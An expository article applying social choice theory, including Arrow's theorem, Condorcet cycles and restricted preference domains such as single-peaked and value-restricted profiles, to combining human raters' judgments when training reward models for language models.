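# Restricted preference domains and majority voting in human feedback for AI

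## Majority votes over model responses and how they run in circles

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions, a restricted preference domain is a limit on the combinations of rankings that members can hold. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that no rule meeting a few modest-looking conditions can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If the members' rankings fall into certain patterns, however, majority voting does produce a consistent group ranking.

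Since about 2023, researchers have applied Arrow's theorem to artificial intelligence. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on the judgments of people who compare model outputs. These people disagree, and the training has to combine their judgments into one standard. Whether it can do so consistently depends in part on whether their preferences fit the patterns for which majority voting works.

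### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the text it must reply to. These responses make up the candidate set, and a rater picks the better of two of them. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of a longer list, which they often then split into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

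On these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The standard statistical tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of log 2 (about 0.69) means odds of two to one, and a lead of about 2.2 means nine to one. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which is close to zero when the winner's score is far ahead and grows steadily as the loser's score moves further ahead. In the last stage, the developers train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a further penalty for moving too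 far from the original model.

Pooling the data hides differences between individual raters. If two thirds of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the pooled data look the same as if every rater wavered and picked A two times in three. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method in effect treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable for arithmetic questions, but when raters want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, even if nobody intended one.

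### Three raters, three answers

Suppose someone with a steady, dull job asks a model whether to quit and open a bakery. Response A recommends keeping the job for a year and trying a weekend market stall first. Response B lists the considerations on each side without making a recommendation. Response C asks about savings, family and experience before offering a view.

Rater 1 wants a definite recommendation (A), will accept a list (B), and finds questions (C) tiresome, so this rater ranks the responses A, B, C. Rater 2 thinks the user should decide, and ranks them B, C, A because the list helps with that, the questions are harmless, and the recommendation is presumptuous. Rater 3 wants advice that fits the person, and so puts the questions first, the recommendation second, and the list last for being too generic to be useful, which gives C, A, B.

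| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

Each rater's preferences here are transitive, meaning that a rater who prefers one response to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. The majority relation, in which one response beats another if more than half the raters prefer it, is not transitive. It runs in a circle, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

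When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. If the raters first compare A with B and then compare the winner with C, they choose C. If they start with B and C, they choose A, and if they start with A and C, they choose B. The response left out of the first vote always wins. Arrow thought that something like this had happened in then-recent sessions of the United States Congress, over whether federal aid should go to no schools, to public schools only, or to both public and parochial schools.

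A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot match majorities that run in a circle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through the arithmetic in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, using the same two-thirds majorities. To match the data, A's score must exceed B's by log 2, B's must exceed C's by log 2, and C's must exceed A's by log 2. These differences add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because each has the same Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer it to a rival. The reward model then predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, although two-thirds of the raters prefer one of them.

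### Arrow's conditions, and the one that majority voting breaks

Arrow's theorem shows that replacing pairwise majority with another rule cannot prevent cycles if the new rule works from rankings alone and must meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their now standard form, as follows.

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every logically possible profile, a profile being the list of all raters' rankings of one candidate set.
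- Pareto: if every rater prefers A to B, the group ranking has A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how the raters rank A against B, and not on where they put C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single rater whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the other raters think.
- A transitive group ranking: the result is an order from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.

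With three or more responses and more than one rater, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting comes close to satisfying all of Arrow's conditions. It gives a result for every pair of responses in any profile. It satisfies Pareto because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference, and it satisfies independence because the vote between A and B doesn't depend on how raters rank C. With three raters, no one is a dictator, because any two can outvote the third. Majority voting fails only on transitivity, and only in some profiles. If ties are not allowed, three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of those profiles produce a cycle. Any restriction that excludes the profiles where transitivity fails therefore lets majority voting satisfy every condition except universal domain, so Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies.

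With an even number of raters, ties can break transitivity even when there is no cycle of strict majorities. Suppose one rater ranks the responses C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C, so transitivity would require a tie between A and C, yet both raters prefer C to A. Majority voting also satisfies non-dictatorship only if the profiles left in the restricted domain are varied enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man on a committee of three always adopts the opinions of whoever is sitting nearest. He is never in the minority, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he is a follower. Neither problem matters much with a large and varied pool of raters.

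Requiring only strict group preference to be transitive, and not indifference, is enough to remove the dependence on voting order. But Allan Gibbard proved that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto, which is little improvement for a pool of raters whose opinions are supposed to count equally.

### When a reward function can agree with every majority

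Arrow's theorem is about rules in general, but the narrower question of whether any reward function can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair of responses matters more to a developer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair splits the raters evenly, such a function exists if and only if the candidate set contains no Condorcet cycle.

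The arithmetic above proves one half of the claim, since a cycle would require A's score to be higher than itself. The other half holds because, without a cycle, the responses can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. Any numbers that decrease down the ranking will then serve as scores, such as the number of rivals each response beats.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a candidate set with a cycle of any length contains a cycle of three. Suppose there are four responses, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to one of three. A set of ten candidates is therefore free of cycles if none of its 120 triples forms one. Likewise, a restriction on preferences prevents all cycles if it prevents cycles of three, so the rest of the theory can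 consider three responses at a time.

In the theorem, scores only have to match the direction of each majority to agree with raters. The Bradley–Terry model must also match the size of each majority, which can be impossible even when there is no cycle. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, the model implies that about 69 percent prefer A to C. If the true figure is 55 percent, the majorities are transitive and scores can match their directions, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all three percentages.

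Even when suitable scores exist, training may not find them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models of limited flexibility, in which each response is a point in space and its score is a polynomial of its coordinates. For every fixed polynomial degree, they construct a case with three voters, two of whom rank everything identically, so their shared ranking is the majority order. Bradley–Terry training still fails to recover this order, and even reverses a pair on which all three voters agree. A restriction on preferences can therefore guarantee that a consistent majority order exists, but the training method has to be judged separately.

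Majority votes can also produce a cycle and still identify a best response. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 percent, while the fourth beats each of them with 53, 52 and 51 percent. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in the candidate set. The cycle means no reward function can agree with all six majorities, but a developer who only wants the best response can still choose the fourth.

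### How the theorem came to human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, was the first to formally apply Arrow's theorem to human feedback, after a brief earlier remark by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Mishra restated the theorem's conditions for raters and concluded that no voting rule lets a group of them align a model while respecting democratic norms. The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users. Its list of four axioms for Arrow's theorem omits universal domain, which it names only when discussing a different theorem, by Amartya Sen, on individual rights. Without universal domain, however, the conclusion does not follow. The paper illustrates its argument with a Condorcet cycle, in which 30, 45 and 25 percent of raters hold the three rankings from the bakery example. Whether real raters ever divide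 that way is an empirical question.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example of 23 voters who prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10 and C to A by 15 to 8, and show that three well-known voting methods each rank the options differently. They generally advise keeping the requirement that a rule handle any rankings and giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives instead, which allows many reasonable methods. Reward training already gives up independence, though not deliberately, because the Borda score it implicitly uses depends on which other responses are in the candidate set. Those who would rather keep independence can restrict the domain instead.

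It is disputed how far these results apply to human feedback. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that an election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, voters who rank all of them, and a winner at the end. Human feedback has an unlimited supply of possible texts, raters who each compare a few pairs, and a reward model that must score text nobody has rated. They also object to reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input is hopeless, because the decision at hand determines which of the theorem's conditions are worth requiring.

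The caution is sound, but sparse data can easily hide a cycle. Developers almost never observe a profile of complete rankings, which represents what raters would say if asked about every pair. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also still applies when the supply of text is unlimited, because a reward function that must score every response must also score any three that form a cycle.

The remaining condition is universal domain. Arrow imposed it because, if nothing is known in advance about people's tastes, a voting rule has to work for all of them. The condition is about the variety of opinions on a given set of responses, so having very varied responses doesn't by itself make it true. Arrow conceded from the start that majority voting would be satisfactory if the "trouble-breeding" patterns could be ruled out beforehand. This is sometimes possible. For example, if selfish people are dividing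 a pie, none of them will prefer a smaller slice.

But a restriction on preferences can look substantial and still exclude no rankings. Arrow considered a person who might receive five units of one good and one of another, or four and two, or three and three. Knowing that this person always wants more of both goods reveals nothing about how they will rank the three bundles. Similarly, knowing that raters all want responses to be both more helpful and more cautious reveals little about how they will rank responses that each trade one quality for the other. Does anything else about the raters, or how they judge, keep their rankings out of the patterns that produce cycles?

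## Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences

Raters may agree on a scale for ordering responses even if they disagree about where on it the best response lies. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting cannot produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when voters agree on the scale in this way. Black had committees in mind, and Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as an example of a question that suits the theory. A member who wants 16 will presumably prefer 17 to 18 and 15 to 14.

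### Five responses on a line

Responses to a risky question seem to fall on a scale too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to generate five types of response, which they place on a spectrum from refusal to compliance. If a user asks how to open a door lock without the key, the five types of response might be as follows.

- A is a flat refusal: "I can't answer that."
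- B refuses and gives the reason, which is that burglars could use the answer.
- C declines as well, but suggests calling a locksmith and explains what proof of residence to have ready.
- D sounds cooperative and describes in general terms how the pins in a lock work, but leaves out anything the user could act on.
- E gives full instructions.

A rater's ranking is single-peaked on this line if, of any two responses on the same side of the rater's favourite, the rater prefers the nearer one. A profile is single-peaked if every rater's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, called the axis. Only the order along the axis matters, and the definition does not restrict how a rater compares responses on opposite sides of the favourite. A rater whose favourite is C must prefer B to A and D to E, but may rank B above D or E above B.

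An equivalent test is often easier to apply. A ranking has a valley if, for some three responses, the rater ranks the one between the other two on the axis below both of them. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove that a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley. If a rater prefers a response farther from the favourite to a nearer one on the same side, then those two responses and the favourite form a valley. Conversely, in any valley the favourite lies to one side of the middle response, and the rater prefers a response on the other side to the middle one, which single-peakedness forbids.

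Here are five raters whose rankings all pass.

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, A, D, E |
| 3 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 4 | D, C, B, E, A |
| 5 | D, E, C, B, A |

Rater 1 wants the model to reveal as little as possible. Rater 3 likes the locksmith suggestion best but prefers even full instructions to a refusal with reasons. Raters 4 and 5 both like the partial answer best and differ only over the full instructions, which rater 5 ranks second and rater 4 ranks fourth. The results of the ten majority comparisons are as follows.

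| Pair | Raters for the first | Raters for the second | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | B, 4 to 1 |
| A or C | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | C, 4 to 1 |
| A or D | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | D, 3 to 2 |
| A or E | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | E, 3 to 2 |
| B or C | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | C, 3 to 2 |
| B or D | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | D, 3 to 2 |
| B or E | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | B, 3 to 2 |
| C or D | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | C, 3 to 2 |
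| C or E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | C, 4 to 1 |
| D or E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | D, 5 to 0 |

C beats all four others, D beats A, B and E, B beats A and E, and E beats only A. The majority relation is therefore the ranking C, D, B, E, A, with no cycles. C is the Condorcet winner, although only rater 3 ranks it first and two raters rank D first. It wins because rater 3 is the median rater, the one in the middle when the raters are ordered by where their favourites lie on the axis (A, B, C, D, D).

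### Black's theorem

The same thing happens with any odd number n of raters. If we order the raters by the positions of their favourites, placing those who share a favourite in any order, the median rater is number (n + 1)/2. We call this rater's favourite M.

If a response X lies to the left of M, the median rater prefers M to X. So does everyone further along the line, because their favourites lie at M or to its right, and M is nearer to those favourites than X is. Together, these raters number (n + 1)/2, which is more than half. If X lies to the right of M, the median rater and everyone earlier in the line prefer M to X, and they also number (n + 1)/2. So M beats every other response.

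This establishes a winner, but a reward function also requires the rest of the majority relation to be transitive. Among any three responses, no rater ranks the one in the middle of the axis, Y, last, since that would be a valley. If the three formed a cycle, Y would lose to one of the others, X, and X would lose to the third, Z. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so some rater would prefer Z to X and X to Y, and so rank Y last, which no rater does. Cycles of three are therefore impossible. An odd number of raters with strict rankings cannot tie, so longer cycles are impossible too, and the majority relation is transitive.

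Elkind and colleagues also give a proof that builds the majority ranking from the top down. Deleting a response from the axis creates no valleys, so after the winner is removed, the median argument still applies to the remaining responses. In the lock example, removing C makes D rater 3's favourite, and D wins the next round. With C and D gone, the favourites are A for rater 1, B for raters 2 and 4, and E for raters 3 and 5, so the median favourite is B. E then beats A, which gives the majority ranking C, D, B, E, A.

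Rater 3 was the median at the start, but by the third round the median was a rater who prefers B. Because the median rater can change between rounds, the majority ranking can differ from every rater's own ranking. Here, rater 3 differs from it only in putting E above B, and rater 4 only in putting D above C. The majority ranking is still single-peaked on the axis, and Elkind and colleagues prove that this is always true when the number of raters is odd.

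With an odd number of raters and enough variety among the profiles, single-peakedness therefore lets majority voting escape Arrow's theorem. A reward model fitted to the same raters' votes may still fail to reproduce the majority ranking. A and E each win six of the fifty votes in the table, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on those votes gives them equal scores, although three of the five raters prefer E to A.

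### Ties, and an axis nobody knows

When the number of raters is even, two raters are in the middle. If they share a favourite, it beats every other response. If they don't, no response defeats either favourite or any response between them, and the vote needs a tie-break. By the same overlap argument, strict majorities still cannot form a cycle, but ties can prevent full transitivity. This happened in the earlier two-rater example, where the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A are both single-peaked on the axis B, C, A.

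According to Vlek, Black's remedy was to let the committee chair decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tidier one due to Hervé Moulin, which is to add a phantom voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same axis. This makes the total number of voters odd, so Black's theorem applies. One phantom can't overturn a unanimous preference among the real raters, and because its ranking never changes, the result for each pair still depends only on how the raters rank that pair.

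A phantom's ranking has to fit the axis, so whoever writes it has to know the axis. Black's theorem doesn't require knowing the axis, because counting votes pair by pair doesn't use it. The result is transitive as long as some axis exists, even if nobody can say what it measures. Elkind and colleagues point out that many algorithms for harder voting problems do need the axis, and they describe fast methods for finding one from a complete set of rankings.

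One can also test whether an axis exists without searching for one. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, report a theorem by Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer that a profile is single-peaked on some axis if and only if it avoids two patterns. One pattern consists of three responses, each of which some rater ranks below the other two. The bakery profile contains this pattern because the first rater ranks the questions last, the second the recommendation, and the third the list. Whichever response goes in the middle of the axis, the rater who ranks it last has a valley there. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking the possible orderings by hand as an exercise.

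The other pattern requires only two raters and four responses. Suppose a cautious rater ranks the flat refusal above the locksmith suggestion and the suggestion above full instructions, while a permissive rater ranks these three the opposite way. The suggestion must then lie between the other two on any axis. Suppose both raters also prefer a fourth response, which asks whether the user is locked out of their own home, to the suggestion. If the question goes on the refusal side of the suggestion, the permissive rater has a valley at the suggestion, because that rater prefers both the question and the instructions to it. If the question goes on the other side, the cautious rater has a valley there, because that rater prefers both the question and the refusal to the suggestion. The raters' shared preference for the question over the suggestion therefore prevents any axis from making both rankings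 single-peaked.

### How much the condition excludes

For a fixed axis of m responses, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked. A rater's last choice must be one of the two ends of the axis, because a single-peaked ranking cannot place a response below both of its neighbours. Once that response is removed, the next-to-last choice must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until only the favourite is left. This takes m − 1 steps, each with two options.

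| Responses | All rankings | Single-peaked on a fixed axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 |

With ten responses, about one ranking in 7,000 is single-peaked on a fixed axis. The condition is easier to meet if the axis can be any ordering of the responses, but it still becomes demanding very quickly as raters are added. Lackner and Lackner calculated the odds for rankings drawn completely at random. With three responses, the chance of a single-peaked profile is 38 percent for five raters, 5 percent for ten, and about one in 8,000 for 25. With five raters and five responses, the chance is below 0.26 percent.

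No one expects real raters to rank at random, so these figures don't predict how often real rankings will be single-peaked. They do suggest that if even a small set of real rankings is single-peaked, near-unanimity is a better explanation than luck. Lackner and Lackner also consider raters who all start from one shared ranking, where a ranking's probability shrinks by a constant factor for each pair it reverses. With a factor of 0.05, fifty raters ranking five responses produce a single-peaked profile at least 49 percent of the time. But raters hardly disagree at that factor, and the estimates they cite from real rankings put it between 0.7 and almost 1. When raters do disagree, single-peaked rankings have to come from a shared axis.

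Single-peakedness also excludes many profiles that majority voting can handle. Three raters ranking three responses can produce 216 profiles, of which 168 are single-peaked on some axis. In the remaining 48, each response is ranked last by a different rater, but only 12 of these produce a majority cycle, and the other 36 do not. *Top Monotonicity* (2011) describes Black's condition as only a sufficient one.

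### A rater who dislikes hedging

Even a reasonable rater's ranking may not fit the line from refusal to compliance. Suppose a rater thinks that a model should either help or say that it won't. This rater likes the full instructions best, accepts a flat refusal because it is at least honest and brief, and can't stand the partial answer. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and a rater could reasonably regard that as the worst response. On the axis from A to E, this ranking has a valley at D, so it is not single-peaked.

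One such rater can be enough to create a majority cycle, depending on how the other raters rank the responses. This can happen even with only three options, the flat refusal, the partial answer and the full instructions.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refusal | Partial answer | Instructions |
| Moderate | Partial answer | Instructions | Refusal |
| Dislikes hedging | Instructions | Refusal | Partial answer |

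The refusal beats the partial answer, the partial answer beats the instructions, and the instructions beat the refusal, each by two votes to one.

The available evidence on refusals doesn't settle how common such raters are. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States evaluate 3,840 responses. On average, participants reacted best to full compliance, next best to partial compliance and worst to flat refusal. Refusal with reasons did slightly better than redirection, so even the averages dip slightly at redirection, though swapping those two types on the axis would remove the dip. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 taxonomy of refusals, cites earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect.

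Average ratings can rise or fall steadily along an ordering of responses even when many individuals rate a middle response below those on either side. In Zheng and colleagues' study, each participant saw each refusal strategy only once, and for a different category of risk, so nobody ranked all five responses to one question. The six reward models and model judges in the study often scored partial compliance lowest of the four strategies that stop short of full compliance. This tentatively suggests that low scores for the hedged answer are not unusual, at least among models trained on human judgments.

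### Lining up the raters instead

Majority voting can still work when a rater prefers both extremes to the middle, provided the raters themselves can be put in a suitable order. A profile is single-crossing if we can order the raters so that, for every pair of responses X and Y, all the raters who prefer X to Y are on one side and all those who prefer Y to X are on the other. The point where preferences switch can differ from pair to pair.

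Economists often apply the idea to taxes. Line up voters by income, and if one voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone poorer should prefer it too, having more to gain from redistribution. Something similar could happen with helpfulness and risk. Suppose all raters agree that a response has helpfulness h and risk r, and each scores it as h − w·r, where the weight w is the amount of helpfulness a rater would give up to avoid one unit of risk. If X is riskier than Y, a rater prefers X when

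w < (h(X) − h(Y)) / (r(X) − r(Y)).

Raters with weights below that threshold prefer X, and raters with weights above it prefer Y. If the two responses are equally risky, everyone prefers the more helpful one. So when raters are ordered by w, the preference between any two responses switches at most once. This result depends on the assumption that raters measure helpfulness and risk identically and differ only in how they trade one off against the other. It would not follow just from every rater wanting responses to be both helpful and safe.

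In *Representative Voter Theorems*, Rothstein (1991) proves a stronger result than Black's theorem for an odd number of raters with single-crossing preferences. The majority ranking is the same as the whole ranking of the rater in the middle of the line, and it is transitive because one person holds it. If this rater prefers X to Y, the raters who agree fill an unbroken stretch from one end of the line. That stretch includes the middle rater and therefore everyone on one side, which makes a majority. The same argument applies to every pair. If the number of raters is even, the group strictly prefers X to Y exactly when both middle raters do. Saporiti and Tohmé (2003) note that economists also call Rothstein's result the "second version" of the median voter theorem.

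The lock example shows that a profile can be single-peaked without being single-crossing. If the five raters could be put in a single-crossing order, the middle rater's ranking would be the majority ranking. But the majority ranking is C, D, B, E, A, and none of the raters holds it.

The reverse is also possible with only three raters. Their weights on risk are 0.5, 1.2 and 2, and the three responses from the hedging example have the following made-up values.

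| Response | Helpfulness | Risk | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1.2 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 10 | 5 | −2 | −10 |
| Partial answer | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | −3 | −7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lenient rater ranks instructions first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. The middle rater ranks them refusal, instructions, partial answer, and the strict rater ranks them refusal, partial answer, instructions. Elkind and colleagues use the same three rankings, with letters for the responses. Going from lenient to strict, the preference between instructions and the partial answer switches once, between the middle and strict raters. The preference on each pair that includes the refusal also switches once, between the lenient and middle raters. The profile is therefore single-crossing. It is not single-peaked on any axis, because each response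 comes last for one rater. The majority ranking is refusal, instructions, partial answer, with each pair decided by two votes to one, and it matches the middle rater's ranking.

The middle rater dislikes hedging as much as the rater who completed the cycle did, but here nobody ranks the partial answer first. This matters because, according to Elkind and colleagues, a single-crossing profile must also be single-peaked if every response is some rater's favourite. In the cycle, every response was some rater's favourite, and no ordering of the three raters would have made the profile single-crossing.

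Single-crossing allows less variety than single-peakedness in large groups. Each new ranking along the line must reverse at least one pair of responses that has not yet switched, and m responses form only m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A single-crossing profile can thus contain at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, which is 7 for four responses. A thousand raters ranking ten responses could give at most 46 different rankings, compared with 512 under single-peakedness on a fixed axis.

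## Value restriction, and restrictions that only most raters meet

Single-peaked profiles depend on an ordering of the responses and single-crossing profiles on an ordering of the raters, but both avoid cycles for the same reason. The six possible rankings of three responses form two sets of three, and within each set, moving the first response of a ranking to the end gives the next ranking. One set is ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings from the bakery example. The other is ACB, CBA and BAC, which can produce a cycle in the opposite direction. A cycle requires all three rankings from one set, and no single-peaked or single-crossing profile contains all three from either.

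Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, gave a more general condition, value restriction, that excludes both sets of rotations and requires no ordering. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three responses includes one that no rater ranks best of the three, or one that no rater ranks in the middle, or one that no rater ranks worst.

### Nine rules for three responses

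When all three rotations are present, each response comes first in one, second in another and third in the remaining one, so the profile cannot be value-restricted. Conversely, a profile is value-restricted if at least one ranking is missing from each set of rotations. Suppose the ranking A, B, C is missing from the first set. There are then three cases, one for each ranking that could be missing from the second set.

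- If B, A, C is missing, nobody ranks C worst, because those were the only two rankings with C at the bottom.
- If A, C, B is missing, nobody ranks A best.
- If C, B, A is missing, nobody ranks B in the middle.

The same happens if the ranking missing from the first set is B, C, A or C, A, B. Each rule bars one of three responses from one of three places, so there are nine possible rules, and they correspond to the nine ways to remove one ranking from each set. Each rule leaves four of the six rankings.

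Value restriction prevents cycles because any two majorities share at least one rater, a fact also used in the proof of Black's theorem. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then some rater belongs to the first two majorities and ranks the responses A, B, C. By the same reasoning, another rater ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. A value-restricted profile never contains all three rankings, so its majority relation is transitive when the number of raters is odd and their rankings are strict.

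Sen's condition covers several conditions that economists already knew. In a single-peaked profile, the response in the middle of the axis is never worst. If instead each rater has a least favourite point and likes responses more the further they are from it, the middle response is never best. The three raters who weighed helpfulness against risk also meet the "never best" rule, since none of them ranked the partial answer first.

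Value restriction lets different triples follow different rules, so with four or more responses it allows more profiles than applying one rule to every triple would. It also covers the cautious and permissive raters, whose rankings fit no single axis. Two raters can rank at most two of any three responses last, which leaves at least one that neither ranks last, so every profile of two raters is value-restricted.

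Sen and the economist Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that when each rater may hold any ranking on a list of permitted rankings, the majority relation is transitive for every odd group of raters if and only if the list is value-restricted. Ken-ichi Inada reached an equivalent result the same year. Elkind and colleagues present a proof of the "only if" part that builds a cycle from any list containing all three rotations. With 101 raters, let 50 hold A, B, C, another 50 hold B, C, A, and one hold C, A, B. A then beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. A developer who wants a guarantee for any mix of raters therefore has to rule out at least one ranking from every set of rotations.

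### When a prior question divides the raters

The rule "never middle" suits cases where raters disagree on a question of principle before they consider anything else. Suppose a user asks a model for a satire on a living politician. Response A is a refusal, B is a rhyming poem and C is a mock news report. Some raters think a model should stay out of politics and put A first. The rest think it should do as asked and put A last. Within each group, some prefer the poem and others the news report.

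| Ranking, best to worst | Raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 15 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| C, B, A | 36 |

This profile is not single-peaked, because every response is some rater's last choice. It is not single-crossing either. All the raters who put A first would have to be at one end of the line, and since raters within each camp disagree about B and C, opinion on that pair would have to switch at least twice along the line.

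Majority voting still produces a ranking without a cycle. Each rater places the refusal above both satires or below both, so it loses to each satire by the same margin, 56 to 45. The news report beats the poem by 51 to 50, and the majority ranking is C, B, A. If most raters had favoured the refusal, it would have beaten both satires. A cycle is impossible in either case because the refusal would have to beat one satire and lose to the other.

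The guarantee holds only if every rater ranks the refusal either first or last. Someone might enjoy the poem but think a fake news report is worse than no satire at all. That rater's ranking is B, A, C, which completes the rotation with A, C, B and C, B, A, both already in the table. A cycle is then possible, although one such rater would not produce it with these numbers.

Inada's group-separability extends the idea to larger sets of responses. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two groups so that each rater ranks one whole group above the other. The split must be the same for all raters, but they can disagree about which group is better.

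Suppose there are five responses to the request for satire: a one-line refusal, a refusal that offers a neutral profile of the politician, a satirical poem, a short satirical news report and a long one. Raters might first decide whether the model should write satire at all, then choose between verse and news, between the short and long news reports, and between the two refusals. These four choices determine a rater's whole ranking, so 2⁴ = 16 rankings are possible. In general, when responses are repeatedly split into two groups until each response is on its own, m responses require m − 1 choices and allow 2^(m−1) rankings, which is also the number of single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis.

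With an odd number of raters, a vote on each of the four choices gives the majority ranking. If most raters prefer satire to refusal, every satire beats every refusal by the same margin, and the vote between verse and news orders the satires. Majority preferences cannot form a cycle because each vote settles the order between two whole groups.

Group-separability is stricter than requiring every triple to contain a response that no rater ranks in the middle. It implies that condition because it splits any three responses into one response and a pair, and every rater ranks the single response above or below both of the others. But the condition can hold without group-separability, as when one rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, D, B. Two raters can put at most two of any three responses in the middle, so every triple meets the condition. Yet the four responses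 can't be split into two groups so that each rater ranks one group entirely above the other.

Real raters may not share the splits. A rater in a hurry might rank the one-line refusal and the short news report above everything else, which would put neither side of the first split entirely above the other. Group-separability would be more plausible if raters answered the same yes-or-no questions in the same order.

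### The largest sets of rankings without cycles

A set of rankings that never produces a cycle is called a Condorcet domain. The largest Condorcet domains show how varied raters' rankings can be while cycles remain impossible, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for them. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, list the exact maximum size for up to eight alternatives. Nobody knows the maximum for nine or more.

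| Responses | All rankings | Largest set without cycles | Share of all rankings | Single-peaked on a fixed axis | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 38% | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 17% | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 6% | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 2% | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 0.6% | 128 | 29 |

The first row follows from the nine rules, each of which leaves four rankings. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023) used a supercomputer to find the last row. In *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, they started from all 40,320 rankings and applied never-rules one at a time to the 56 possible triples, discarding branches that could only repeat earlier results. They found that the largest set contains 224 rankings and is the only one of that size, apart from relabelling the alternatives.

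For ten responses, the largest set that Karpov and colleagues found has 1,104 rankings, about one in 3,300 of the total. They also show that the maximum size for m responses grows at least as fast as about 2.198^m. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that it grows no faster than c^m for some constant c. The total number of rankings, m!, eventually outgrows every such exponential, so the largest set's share of all rankings tends to zero.

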